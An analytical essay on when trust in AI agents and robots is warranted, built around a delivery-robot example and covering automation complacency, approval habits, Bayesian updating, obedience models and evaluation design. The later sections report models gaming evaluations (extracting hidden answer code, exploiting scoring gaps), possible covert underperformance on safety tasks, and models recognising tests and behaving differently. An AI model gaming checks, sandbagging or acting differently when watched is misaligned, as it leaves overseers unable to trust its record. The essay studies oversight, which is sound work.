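An AI system's tone can be evidence of its reliability. A developer could train a model to hedge when it is likely to be wrong and to answer plainly when it is likely to be right. If the model then became less reliable and hedged more as a result, a user who paid attention to its tone would trust it less, and her trust would be at least partly warranted. She couldn't judge reliability from the tone of a model that always sounds confident, or from that of a delivery robot that announces "Rerouting for faster delivery" in the same cheerful voice whether its lens is clean or dirty.

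### How uneventful use lowers attention

A person can also begin with well-founded trust and gradually stop checking whether it is still deserved. Mehrotra and colleagues trace the study of this problem to the 1980s, when researchers found that people using computerised decision aids tended to accept clearly wrong advice, and called this "automation bias" or "automation-induced complacency". Knee and Schryver, who studied how operators work with intelligent machines, thought the problem arose partly because machines consistently performed well at tasks that operators did not fully understand, either for lack of training or because they had no active part in the work. Operators might then accept the machine's actions without asking what they were for.

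Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how consistent reliability affects people's monitoring of automation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants handled two parts of a flight simulation themselves while an automated system watched the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low for others. Participants noticed about 33 per cent of the missed faults when reliability was constant and about 82 per cent when it varied. People did much better when monitoring the gauges was their only task, which suggests that complacency depends heavily on having something else to do.

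The experiment measured how many failures people noticed, not how much they trusted the automation, so the three-step test does not apply to it directly. But a person who misses two-thirds of the failures will be slow to adjust her trust, even if she is willing to change her mind.

These were short sessions in a simulator, where a missed fault did no harm. The overseer works under conditions that should make complacency more likely. She has other work, and the delivery robot fails on its usual route only about once in 90 deliveries, so she may watch for days without seeing anything go wrong. Her attention may be at its lowest when the robot turns left, even though departures from the usual route fail four times in ten.

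### Approvals by users of AI agents

Companies that run AI agents can see how people's supervision changes over months of real work. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined the use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve its actions one by one or let it proceed without asking. New users gave it full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

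That looks like habit, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching for trouble and stepping in. This is plausible, but the higher interruption rate is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. A user who must approve each action can refuse a bad one, so she has less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions are also likely to be those for whom the agent works well, and they may give it harder tasks.

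Anthropic also reported that between August and December 2025, its own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times a session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Warranted trust would explain this drop, but so would habit, because the staff were also gaining experience throughout those months. The two explanations would predict different behavior only if the agent got worse. Staff would then start intervening more if their trust was warranted, but not if they were acting from habit.

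An approval rate alone does not show whether users read the requests they approve. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic said that users approve 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests and that it wanted to reduce the fatigue caused by so many requests. If 93 per cent of the requests were harmless, users who read each one carefully would also approve 93 per cent, though not necessarily the same requests as users who clicked without looking.

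Experience with an AI tool does not always lead to automatic approval. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, cite a survey of 410 developers in which even daily users of an AI tool accepted few of its suggestions at first. But reading a suggestion before accepting it is a different task from supervising an agent that acts. V and colleagues also describe how a developer can stop checking without being fatigued. She approves one agent's design for a program, and a second agent writes code from it. She never rereads the design, so her single approval covers all later work that depends on it, including any mistakes she overlooked in the design.

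### When checking less is reasonable

A defender of experienced users can reply that checking takes time, and that a good record is a reason to check less. The delivery robot example supports this. Suppose a check takes 5 points' worth of the overseer's time and always reveals whether a delivery is about to fail. On the values used earlier, a failed delivery loses 200 points and stopping the robot in time gains 50, so each failure she catches is worth 250 points.

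| | Failure rate | Average gain from a check | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected route | 1.1% | 2.8 points | 5 points |
| Departure | 40% | 100 points | 5 points |

She is right to stop checking ordinary deliveries, but she should still check when the robot leaves its usual route. If she used the robot's overall failure rate of 5 per cent, the average gain from checking would be 12.5 points, so she would check every delivery and waste time on those that follow the usual route. She needs a signal, such as a sound, when the robot leaves that route, because she is no longer watching it.

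If the failure rate on the usual route rose above 2 per cent, checking ordinary deliveries would be worth the cost again. She could detect such a rise by inspecting a few of them at random, which would cost her little.

An overseer who reasonably saves effort checks routine work less but still looks closely at departures from expected behavior and at deliveries whose loss would do serious harm, whereas habit leads her to check everything less. Companies that run agents could look for this difference by reporting approvals separately for routine, unusual and irreversible actions. They could also compare how long a user takes to approve a request with how long it would take her to read it.

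An experiment could separate the effect of the robot's record from the effect of repetition. One overseer would approve 1,000 deliveries herself, while another would read an accurate report of the same deliveries and their outcomes. Both would then supervise the same robot. If only the record matters, the two should check the robot's work about equally often. If the first checks much less often, repetition is probably responsible, although the report may also have left out something she learned by watching.

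The researchers could then have the robot ask permission to cut through the records room, in a simulation where approval has no effect, and count how many overseers agree. In the third and last step, they would lower the robot's success rate without changing how it looks or sounds, and count how many failures it takes before each overseer starts checking again.

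## What an unexpected action tells the overseer

An overseer who sets aside appearance and habit still has to decide what the left turn is evidence of. Before the delivery robot turned, the odds of success were 19 to 1, because 950 of its 1,000 deliveries had succeeded. Sixty of those 950 successes (about 6 per cent) were departures, compared with 40 of the 50 failures (80 per cent). Departures are about 13 times as common among failures as among successes, so seeing one lowers the odds of success to 3 to 2. The turn is evidence of failure, but it is still more likely to be sound than not.

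### Updating the odds

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 60 per cent chance is the same as odds of 3 to 2. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the departure is sound than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, combines them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

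Suppose the overseer finds that the building calendar lists maintenance today in the corridor the robot avoided. In the robot's record, the calendar listed maintenance for 40 per cent of sound departures, since blocked corridors are a common reason for a good detour. It listed maintenance for only 10 per cent of unsound departures, because a dirty lens is unrelated to the calendar. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, and the odds that the departure was sound rise from 3:2 to 6:1. Counting the 100 past departures gives the same result, since the calendar listed maintenance for 24 sound departures and 4 unsound ones.

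| Calendar entry for the avoided corridor | Sound | Not sound | Chance that the departure is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 24 | 4 | 86% |
| Nothing | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| All departures | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The chance is 86 per cent, just above the 83 per cent she needs, so she lets the robot continue. This earns her 57 points on average, compared with 50 for stopping it.

An empty calendar would have lowered the chance to 50 per cent, and she has to count that against the robot if she counts a maintenance entry in its favor. The calendar also helps less than she might expect from the 86 per cent figure, because it lists maintenance for only 28 departures in 100. Consulting it every time would raise her average from 50 points to 52, so it is worth checking only if that takes little time.

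The decision is also close. If the record had contained five rather than four unsound departures that coincided with maintenance, the chance would have been 24 in 29, slightly below the threshold, and she should have stopped the robot.

The robot's screen looks equally tidy on sound and unsound departures, and "Office Mail" is painted on its side in both cases. These signs have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the odds at 3 to 2, so trust based on them is unwarranted. Trust based on the calendar would fall if the robot's lens got dirty, because more of its departures would then happen in corridors with no maintenance.

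She can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Suppose she sees a maintenance notice taped to the corridor door. The caretaker printed it from the calendar, so it adds almost no information, and multiplying by 4 again would wrongly give her odds of 24 to 1. Likelihood ratios multiply only when each piece of evidence would be informative even to someone who already had the others.

Maintenance is evidence that the corridor is blocked, but it doesn't show that the robot will stay out of the personnel records room. Detours through that room to avoid a real blockage will coincide with maintenance as often as permitted detours do. Some of the four failures in the table may be detours through that room, so the overseer should still watch which door the robot approaches.

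### From surprise to suspicion

The overseer starts from a record of departures, and people without one may reason differently. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes an observer who has several models of what a robot might be doing, plus an "unknown" model for the possibility that she doesn't understand the robot or that it has malfunctioned. The unknown model starts with a low probability, and every behavior is equally likely under it. In this account, a robot's behavior is explicable to the extent that the observer can attribute it to one of her other models.

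Suppose an observer is 99 per cent sure that she understands a delivery robot. If she is right, it would turn left here once in 1,000 times. If she is wrong, it is equally likely to go left, right or straight on. After one left turn, the odds that she doesn't understand the robot are (0.01 × 1/3) to (0.99 × 0.001), or about 3.4 to 1, which raises that probability from 1 per cent to 77 per cent.

This account explains surprise well, but she can't use it to decide whether to stop the robot, because the unknown model covers both a robot that has detected real crates and one with a dirty lens. An overseer who assumes that any behavior she doesn't understand is a malfunction will stop many robots that have good reason to depart from what she expected.

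Sreedharan and colleagues tested parts of the account online with pictures of an office robot. In one test, 22 people who had expected the robot to go straight to its goal rated their surprise at a less direct route. The average was 8.2 out of 10 on a map with other routes closer to the straight line, and 7.6 on a map without them. The difference is small (p = 0.04) but makes sense, because a 50-step detour should look more suspicious if the robot could have taken a permitted 40-step one.

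In another test, participants learned that the robot might be fetching coffee or mail, or doing some other task. It then took a roundabout path from which it could no longer reach the mail. Ruling out the mail would by itself favor coffee, but 27 of 30 people concluded that the robot was after neither. When it took a more natural path, 28 of 31 correctly said coffee. The instructions mentioned other tasks and the picture included a plant and a bin, which encouraged people to consider purposes besides coffee and mail, but an office offers at least as many other purposes.

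*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) adds that people may form new hypotheses about an agent when it behaves unexpectedly. The overseer might think of maintenance only after the robot has turned. The turn can reasonably suggest that explanation but does little to confirm it, since it is easy to invent a story that fits a turn she has already seen. Checking the calendar does test the explanation, because the calendar could have shown no maintenance.

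### Supervisors of a surprising robot

In the experiment by Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, participants supervised a robot whose map differed from theirs. As in the office, they gained 100 points if the robot succeeded and 50 if they stopped it, and lost 200 if it failed. A participant who was watching should therefore have let the robot continue only if she was at least 83 per cent sure it would succeed. After each of the ten rounds, participants rated how predictable and dependable the robot was, how much faith they had in it for similar situations, and how much they trusted it overall. Their trust score was the average of the four ratings.

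Zahedi, Verma and colleagues recruited 79 people but excluded anyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer, because such participants had seen too little of the robot. But they may have been the people who trusted it most. Judging from the reported statistics, 31 of the 41 people in the two groups most relevant here remained.

In the last round, trust was much lower in the robot that always took its own route (0.385) than in the one that first acted as expected (0.74), with strong evidence that the difference was real (p = 0.0008). A mixed ANOVA, which tested whether trust changed by different amounts in the two groups between the first and last rounds, gave weaker evidence (p = 0.096, above the usual cut-off of 0.05). Removing one possible outlier lowered this p-value to 0.043, but that is not very convincing because the participant was dropped after the result was known.

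The timing of the first rating may explain part of the discrepancy. Participants gave it after the first round, when some had already seen the robot act strangely, so the ANOVA would not detect any trust they lost in that round. After that round, trust in the always-surprising robot stayed roughly level, while trust in the other robot rose. The experiment therefore suggests that unexpected routes kept trust from growing, not that they steadily destroyed it.

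Zahedi, Verma and colleagues scored the robot's plans and people's watching together, with lower scores being better. The average was 3,170 when the robot always took the expected route and 156 when it adapted to people's trust. Much of this gap depends on how the researchers drew the maps, since in one task the expected route scored 500 and the robot's own best route 19. The data also support the assumption that people watch less when they trust the robot more. They watched an estimated 72 per cent of the time at the lowest of four trust levels and 23 per cent at the highest.

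### Whether the distrust was unwarranted

The participants had good reasons to be suspicious. They had read in the instructions that the robot should take the shortest path, but in three of the four tasks its best route was impossible on the map they saw, and in the fourth it was longer than the route they expected. They had also read that the robot might sense or believe something they did not, and that what it sensed or believed was "not necessarily true". So they knew the maps might differ but had no reason to prefer the robot's.

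Under the causal definition, most of the distrust was still unwarranted. The robot could reach its goal every time and took the shortest path on the correct map, so the low ratings did not come from an inability to keep its contract. The participants' distrust was reasonable given what they knew, but mistaken. Those who stopped the robot had little chance to correct it, because they did not see the robot succeed.

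Part of the low score may not reflect distrust, because one of the four questions asked how predictable the robot was, and an accurate answer was "not very". But this can't explain the whole gap, because someone who gave the surprising robot 0.74 on the other three questions and zero for predictability would still have scored 0.555.

The higher trust in the other group is also open to question, because success on expected routes is weak evidence about how the robot will do on other routes. If the expected route is passable, a robot with a faulty map can follow it as well as one with a good map. The early rounds show that the robot can drive and carry coffee, but they provide little evidence about whether its own map is accurate (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

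Trusting this robot did no harm, because its map was correct by assumption. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues suggest that a less certain robot's planning include a large penalty for failing while nobody is watching, so that its overseer does not come to trust it completely. This would help only if the robot accounts for the possibility that it is wrong, and a robot with a dirty lens may treat the crates it detects as certain.

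Good outcomes do not always increase trust either. Mirsky warns that a system may lose a person's trust if it overrides her in a way that conflicts with her intuition, even when the outcome is good. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues studied a milder intervention in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026). In their simulation, 157 people planned a course schedule with a human advisor, who in some conditions missed an invalid choice. In some conditions an AI assistant then caught the mistake, either because the advisor consulted it or because it was monitoring the conversation. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. The advisor's errors lowered trust in the advisor, but visible corrections did not raise trust in the AI.

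Catching an error should count as some evidence that an AI works, so these people may have updated too little. But each of them saw only one session, and many people already expect software to check course requirements well. A correction that everyone expected would have a likelihood ratio near 1.

### Overruling a mistaken order

When a robot's judgment conflicts with a person's instruction, its designer has to decide which should prevail. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a robot whose goal is to satisfy its owner's preferences, which she knows and it does not. Each action has certain features, such as speed or distance, and her preferences are weights on those features. The value of action a is θ·φ(a), where φ(a) lists its features and θ lists her weights. She usually orders the best action but sometimes makes mistakes:

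P(she orders a) ∝ exp(θ·φ(a) / β)

The larger β is, the more random her orders are. The robot estimates θ from her orders so far, then takes the best action under that estimate, even if she has just ordered something else. Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as how much better this does, on average, than following her orders.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot acting on the best estimate of its overseer's preferences (the average of the possible weights, given her orders so far) never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two robots behave identically only if the overseer never makes a mistake. Otherwise, the first robot can use earlier orders to recognise a slip. Suppose the overseer has sent medicine by the fastest route forty times and today selects the slowest, which is next to it on the menu. A robot that takes the fastest route anyway will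 probably serve her better. An overseer who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders reveal less about it.

This assumes that the robot's model includes every feature the overseer cares about. Suppose the model describes routes only by their length, and there are routes of 30, 40 and 50 steps. Someone who liked short routes would choose 30, and someone who liked long ones would choose 50, so no preference about length explains an order to take 40. The robot will treat the order as a mistake and go another way. But the overseer may have ordered the 40-step route because the 30-step one goes through the personnel records room. If the model had a feature for confidentiality, it could explain her order.

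In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model was missing relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than a fully obedient one. They therefore recommend erring toward models that are too complex rather than too simple.

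They also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and works out for each one whether it would have followed that order if it had received no others. If the model is complete and the robot uses a standard estimation method, choosing the weights that make the orders most probable, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the model probably lacks a feature and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

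The check can only detect omissions that affect the early orders. If none of the overseer's first ten orders involves confidential rooms, the robot will pass, start using its own judgment, and misread the first order that does. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This seems right for the records room, since permission is the kind of feature a route planner may lack. It doesn't settle the case of the left turn, because the overseer expected the robot to go straight on but never ordered it to.

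### Refusing a harmful order

Milli and colleagues' robot has no information that its owner lacks. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which the system can detect a danger that the person cannot. Its model, based on a guide dog and its handler, is a game between a leader, who proposes actions, and a follower, who obeys or refuses.

Every action reaches the goal, harms the leader, or does neither. The leader knows which actions reach the goal but can't tell which of the others are harmful. The follower can recognise all three kinds. If the follower refuses an action, nothing changes and the leader proposes another. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or is harmed.

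| Outcome | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The leader reaches the goal | +1 | 0 |
| The follower refuses a harmful action | 0 | +1 |
| The follower refuses a harmless action | 0 | −1 |
| The follower obeys a harmful action | −1 | −1 |

The follower's best strategy is to refuse harmful actions and obey all others. The leader's best strategy is to propose actions that lead to the goal whenever such actions exist. Hornig and Mirsky argue that if a safe path exists, two players who follow these strategies will reach the goal in a finite number of steps. The follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, so a designer could build a safety system that has information only about hazards.

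If no safe path exists, the players are in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. This is a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. Suppose the delivery robot is in a lobby with two exits, one through the records room and the other down a flooded staircase. The overseer keeps telling it to deliver the parcel, but it refuses to take either exit each time, so nobody is harmed and the parcel never arrives.

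The follower earns a point for every harmful order it refuses and could keep earning points forever, so it has a reason to prefer being stuck in a trap to reaching the goal. The leader can resist by repeatedly proposing actions that reach the goal, where they are available, because the follower loses a point each time it refuses one. A designer could also remove the incentive by giving the follower no points for a correct refusal and keeping the penalties. The follower would still refuse harmful actions, because zero is better than −1, but it would gain nothing from being stuck.

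The game assumes that the follower never misjudges an action, so a refusal is conclusive evidence of danger. A real robot makes mistakes. Suppose one order in ten is harmful, and the robot refuses 95 per cent of harmful orders and 5 per cent of harmless ones. A refusal is then 19 times as likely for a harmful order as for a harmless one, which raises the odds that the order is harmful from 1:9 to 19:9. About a third of the robot's refusals would be mistaken. Even if it refused ten orders in a row, the overseer could not easily tell real danger from a broken sensor, because a single fault, such as a dirty lens, could have caused all ten refusals.

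Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real systems are faulty and might also obey a harmful order, and that their game leaves out environments that change over time. The follower in their game can also only refuse an order, which usually leaves the person where she was. The delivery robot, by contrast, starts a new plan when it turns left, and if that plan is mistaken, the robot can end up in the records room.

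### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the office, the robot may know about the crates, while the overseer knows how much she minds a late parcel or a trip through confidential files. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models this kind of situation. Only the AI knows whether its proposed action is safe, and only the human knows how much she values each outcome. The AI can act at once or ask first, and if it asks, the human can trust it or step in.

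In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to lift an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a damaged bracket that the operator cannot see from the floor. The lift is worth 430 points to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is not. On average the lift looks worth 49 points (0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840), so she would let it go ahead. She would also approve the lift if the robot asked for oversight and she treated the request as routine. Asking carries a 100-point penalty, so the robot has no reason to ask. It lifts the item, and the stack collapses.

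The result changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from a request that the shelf is unsafe, whatever she believed before, and she stops the lift. If the robot asked before every lift, a request would be equally likely whether or not the shelf was safe, and she could learn nothing from it. Tong concludes that designers should make requests credible, for example by keeping them rare. Otherwise, the operator may learn only from accidents, and in the example nine out of ten lifts from a damaged shelf drop something.

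In the left-turn case, Tong's model is consistent with the overseer deferring to the robot about the crates but not about whether it has permission to turn. A request from the robot would help her most when its best route conflicts with something she might care about.

But Tong's robot always knows whether its proposal is dangerous, so if it asks only about hazards, its silence means the action is safe. The delivery robot can ask only about problems it detects. With a dirty lens it would detect nothing wrong with its detour, and an overseer who took its silence as reassurance would let it continue.

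## Evidence from past performance

When the delivery robot turns left, its overseer can't inspect the lens, but she can look up how its earlier departures from expected behavior turned out. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on this kind of evidence extrinsic. A patient trusts a doctor extrinsically when she relies on his long history of correct diagnoses, or on his degree from a school known for hard exams, instead of trying to follow his reasoning.

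Extrinsic trust can be warranted because trustworthiness produces a good record, but only if whoever compiled the record used a method that would have exposed an untrustworthy system. Jacovi and colleagues therefore say that extrinsic trust is essentially trust in the evaluation.

### Experts, deployment data and test sets

Jacovi and colleagues describe three ways to get such evidence, one of which is to ask an expert. The expert need not trust the system herself, since she may lose nothing if it fails, and whether to believe her is a matter of trust between people. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the assessment as formal oversight. Relying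 on the assessment therefore also means trusting METR's account of its dealings with OpenAI.

Experts can also examine an evaluation instead of the system itself. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement, agreed in November 2026, in which its staff will work at OpenAI and check how well the company's internal tests capture behavior such as deception.

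Data from deployment, such as the robot's 1,000 deliveries, are the most realistic evidence, but nobody controls which situations they cover. The record includes 100 departures because the robot happened to encounter blocked corridors and faults, and it may not include a flood. It can also be hard to tell whether the system did the right thing. The log will usually include a parcel's arrival, but it will include a trip through the personnel records room only if someone saw it or a sensor on the door detected it.

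With a test set, the evaluator chooses the cases. Test sets usually represent real use less well, but they can concentrate on one contract. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, showing that a model works equally well for two large groups of people of different races is evidence that it will keep a commitment not to discriminate by race. An engineer could block corridors with crates, leave the records room open as the quickest way round, and see where the robot goes. She could stage 17 departures in a day or two, while in ordinary use that many would take about 170 deliveries.

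Evidence from deployment or a test set depends on three conditions, and the delivery robot's record could fail any of them.

| Condition | How the robot's record could fail it |
|---|---|
| The data are accurate and represent the cases the contract covers. | Nobody logged what the robot did at night. |
| Little has changed since someone collected them. | The lens got dirty this morning. |
| The measure matches the contract. | The log counts every parcel that arrives as a success. |

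Jacovi and colleagues also write that a trustworthy evaluation guarantees that only a capable system can pass. No finite test can guarantee this, because an incapable robot may pass by luck. A more realistic requirement is that an incapable system would probably fail. A thousand trips down a clear corridor do not meet even this requirement as a test of departures from expected behavior, because a robot that handles departures badly could still complete every trip.

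### Whether testing is enough

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that being able to run a system at will is necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, and that understanding its inner workings is neither. Shen treats an AI system as a function that turns inputs into outputs. A contract consists of the inputs the system will meet, the tasks it has to do with them, and a rule for what counts as success. These all concern behavior, so someone who can run the system on any input can collect whatever evidence the contract requires. Doctors already trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients check their pulse by hand after getting a pacemaker but gradually stop.

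The argument that testing is necessary is less formal. Programmers may trust a short program after reading it, but they test a long one, and some programs have behavior that nobody can determine without running them. Medicine likewise requires trials of a new drug, however good the theory behind it. Shen concedes that reading can be enough when both the system and the contract are simple, so the paper's title is stronger than its argument. If a few lines of the robot's planner delete every route through a forbidden room, an engineer who reads them learns more about that rule than she would from watching a hundred trips, though she would still have to check that the map marks the right room.

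The claim that testing is sufficient follows from Shen's definitions, but it shows only that the evidence can be obtained in principle. Shen admits that collecting it may take enormous effort. If testers have plenty of cases of the kind the contract covers, they can measure the success rate directly, which Shen calls estimation. Otherwise they must test on other cases and reason from those, which Shen calls inference. Inference can easily go wrong. When early medical models did well on data from one hospital, people wrongly concluded that they would do well at another.

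An overseer judging a departure usually has to rely on inference, because she can't test the robot in next month's flood. Shen's assumption that a system always gives the same output for the same input does not help her much, because the robot's input includes everything its lens picks up, and no two trips give it the same input.

Knowing how a system works is most useful when the system departs from expected behavior. Shen grants that this knowledge requires less data, works better when contracts are vague, and is especially good for revealing failures. A researcher who discovers that an image classifier identifies chocolate sauce by looking for spoons can predict, without testing it, that it will mislabel a picture of a clean spoon. Shen is right that a doctor doesn't need to see inside an electrocardiogram machine, which does the same job every day under similar conditions, but the argument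 is weaker for a robot that has just left its usual route.

### How many clean departures are enough

Suppose the manufacturer cleans the delivery robot's lens and corrects its map. The old record of 60 successes in 100 departures no longer applies, so the overseer starts a new one. If the robot's next n departures all succeed, she can calculate how low its true success rate might still be.

If that rate is p and the departures are independent of one another, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would have produced such a good record less than 5 per cent of the time. The lowest rate that remains, known as the 95 per cent lower bound, satisfies pⁿ = 0.05, so

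p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Departures, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 54.9% |
| 10 | 74.1% |
| 16 | 82.9% |
| 17 | 83.8% |
| 100 | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 12,000 | 99.975% |

On the values used earlier, the overseer should let a departure continue if its chance of success is above 83.3 per cent, so she needs 17 clean departures. If a failure loses 200,000 points instead of 200, perhaps because the records room now holds medical files and a breach would lead to a lawsuit, the threshold rises to 99.975 per cent and she needs about 12,000. At one departure in ten deliveries, that would take 120,000 deliveries, or 120 times the robot's whole history. This method's bound is roughly 1 − 3/n for large n, so she has to double the number of clean departures to halve the failure rate she can't rule out.

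A trial of 17 departures will also reject many good robots. One that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has only a 42 per cent chance of succeeding in all 17. The overseer could decide beforehand to run a longer trial that allows one failure, which would require at least 26 successes in 27 departures. But she can't keep testing until the robot succeeds 17 times in a row and ignore its earlier failures, because a robot that fails one time in five would eventually do this as well, after about 217 departures on average.

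The lower bound is cautious, and someone who wants to maximise her average score should use her best estimate of the success rate instead. If she initially thought every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, her estimate after n clean departures would be (n + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate passes the lower threshold after five departures and the higher one after about 4,000. But her starting assumption is generous to a robot that failed 40 times in 100 before its repair. Shen recommends pessimistic starting assumptions for AI systems, because they often learn shortcuts that work in training and fail elsewhere. With either method, an overseer who has a lot to lose needs thousands of clean departures.

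### When the next departure is unlike earlier ones

These calculations assume that the next departure will resemble the ones in the record. Ordinary deliveries fit this assumption better, because they follow the same corridor under the same conditions. A departure usually happens because something is unusual, and the cause can differ each time. Seventeen detours around the same crates in the same week are little better evidence than one, since they mainly show how the robot deals with those crates.

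The overseer's own decisions can also distort the record. If she blocks the departures that look most suspicious, a clean record shows that the ones she allows are usually safe, but it doesn't show what would happen if she allowed them all.

For AI agents, the length of the task matters too. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that an evaluation is most useful when it reflects the kinds and lengths of tasks the system does in deployment. If an agent gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it will complete 98 per cent of 20-step tasks but only about 14 per cent of 2,000-step ones.

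A system's past record also becomes less relevant when a new version is released. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) warns that traditional evaluations can miss kinds of misbehavior that first appear in a new model, which developers then discover only after release.

Changing how a task is described can change how well a model performs it. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz cites an OpenAI experiment that presented otherwise matched coding tasks to GPT-6 Astra as either safety research or capabilities research. The model met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and about 16 per cent on the capabilities versions. Marcus Williams, commenting on the result, said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically. Whatever the cause, anyone who used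 its record on capabilities research to predict its performance on safety research would have overestimated it.

### Whether a breach counts as a failure

A record also depends on what counts as success, and METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software for running agents.

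The delivery robot would have the same problem if, in 25 of its original 40 failed departures, it had brought the parcel to the right room but cut through the records room to save time. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol appear below beside the three success rates the overseer could calculate for the robot.

| How the evaluator treats breaches | Robot's successful departures | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (95% interval) |
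|---|---|---|
| As failures | 60 of 100 (60%) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leaves them out | 60 of 75 (80%) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | 85 of 100 (85%) | More than 270 hours |

An overseer who counted the breaches as successes would let the robot continue, because 85 per cent is above her threshold. Counting this way can suit someone who wants to know what a system could achieve by any means, such as a security team preparing for an attack. But an overseer who wants to know whether the robot will keep its contract should count breaches as failures, as METR's standard method does.

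Leaving the breaches out removes the cases in which the robot took a forbidden shortcut, which are the ones she most needs to know about. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also left METR with no data on several long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Even the strictest method counts undetected cheating as success.

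More recent models vary widely in how often they cheat. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by the company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring 0.8 per cent of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. How breaches are treated would hardly affect GPT-6.2 Astra's score on those tests, but it could decide Gemini 3.8 Flash's. A low rate is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

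### When a system can recognize a test

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In March 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI wrote that this ability had already influenced the results of tests of whether models behave as their developers intend.

Models could distinguish tests from real use well before that. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which researchers asked nine models to classify 1,000 transcripts as tests or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. All the models classified too many transcripts as tests. The study measured whether models could recognize a test when asked, not whether they would then act differently.

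System cards suggest that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a growing problem. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its behavioral audit, compared with 32, 35 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how to adjust the test results.

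*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar real work. All six behaved worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gaps at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

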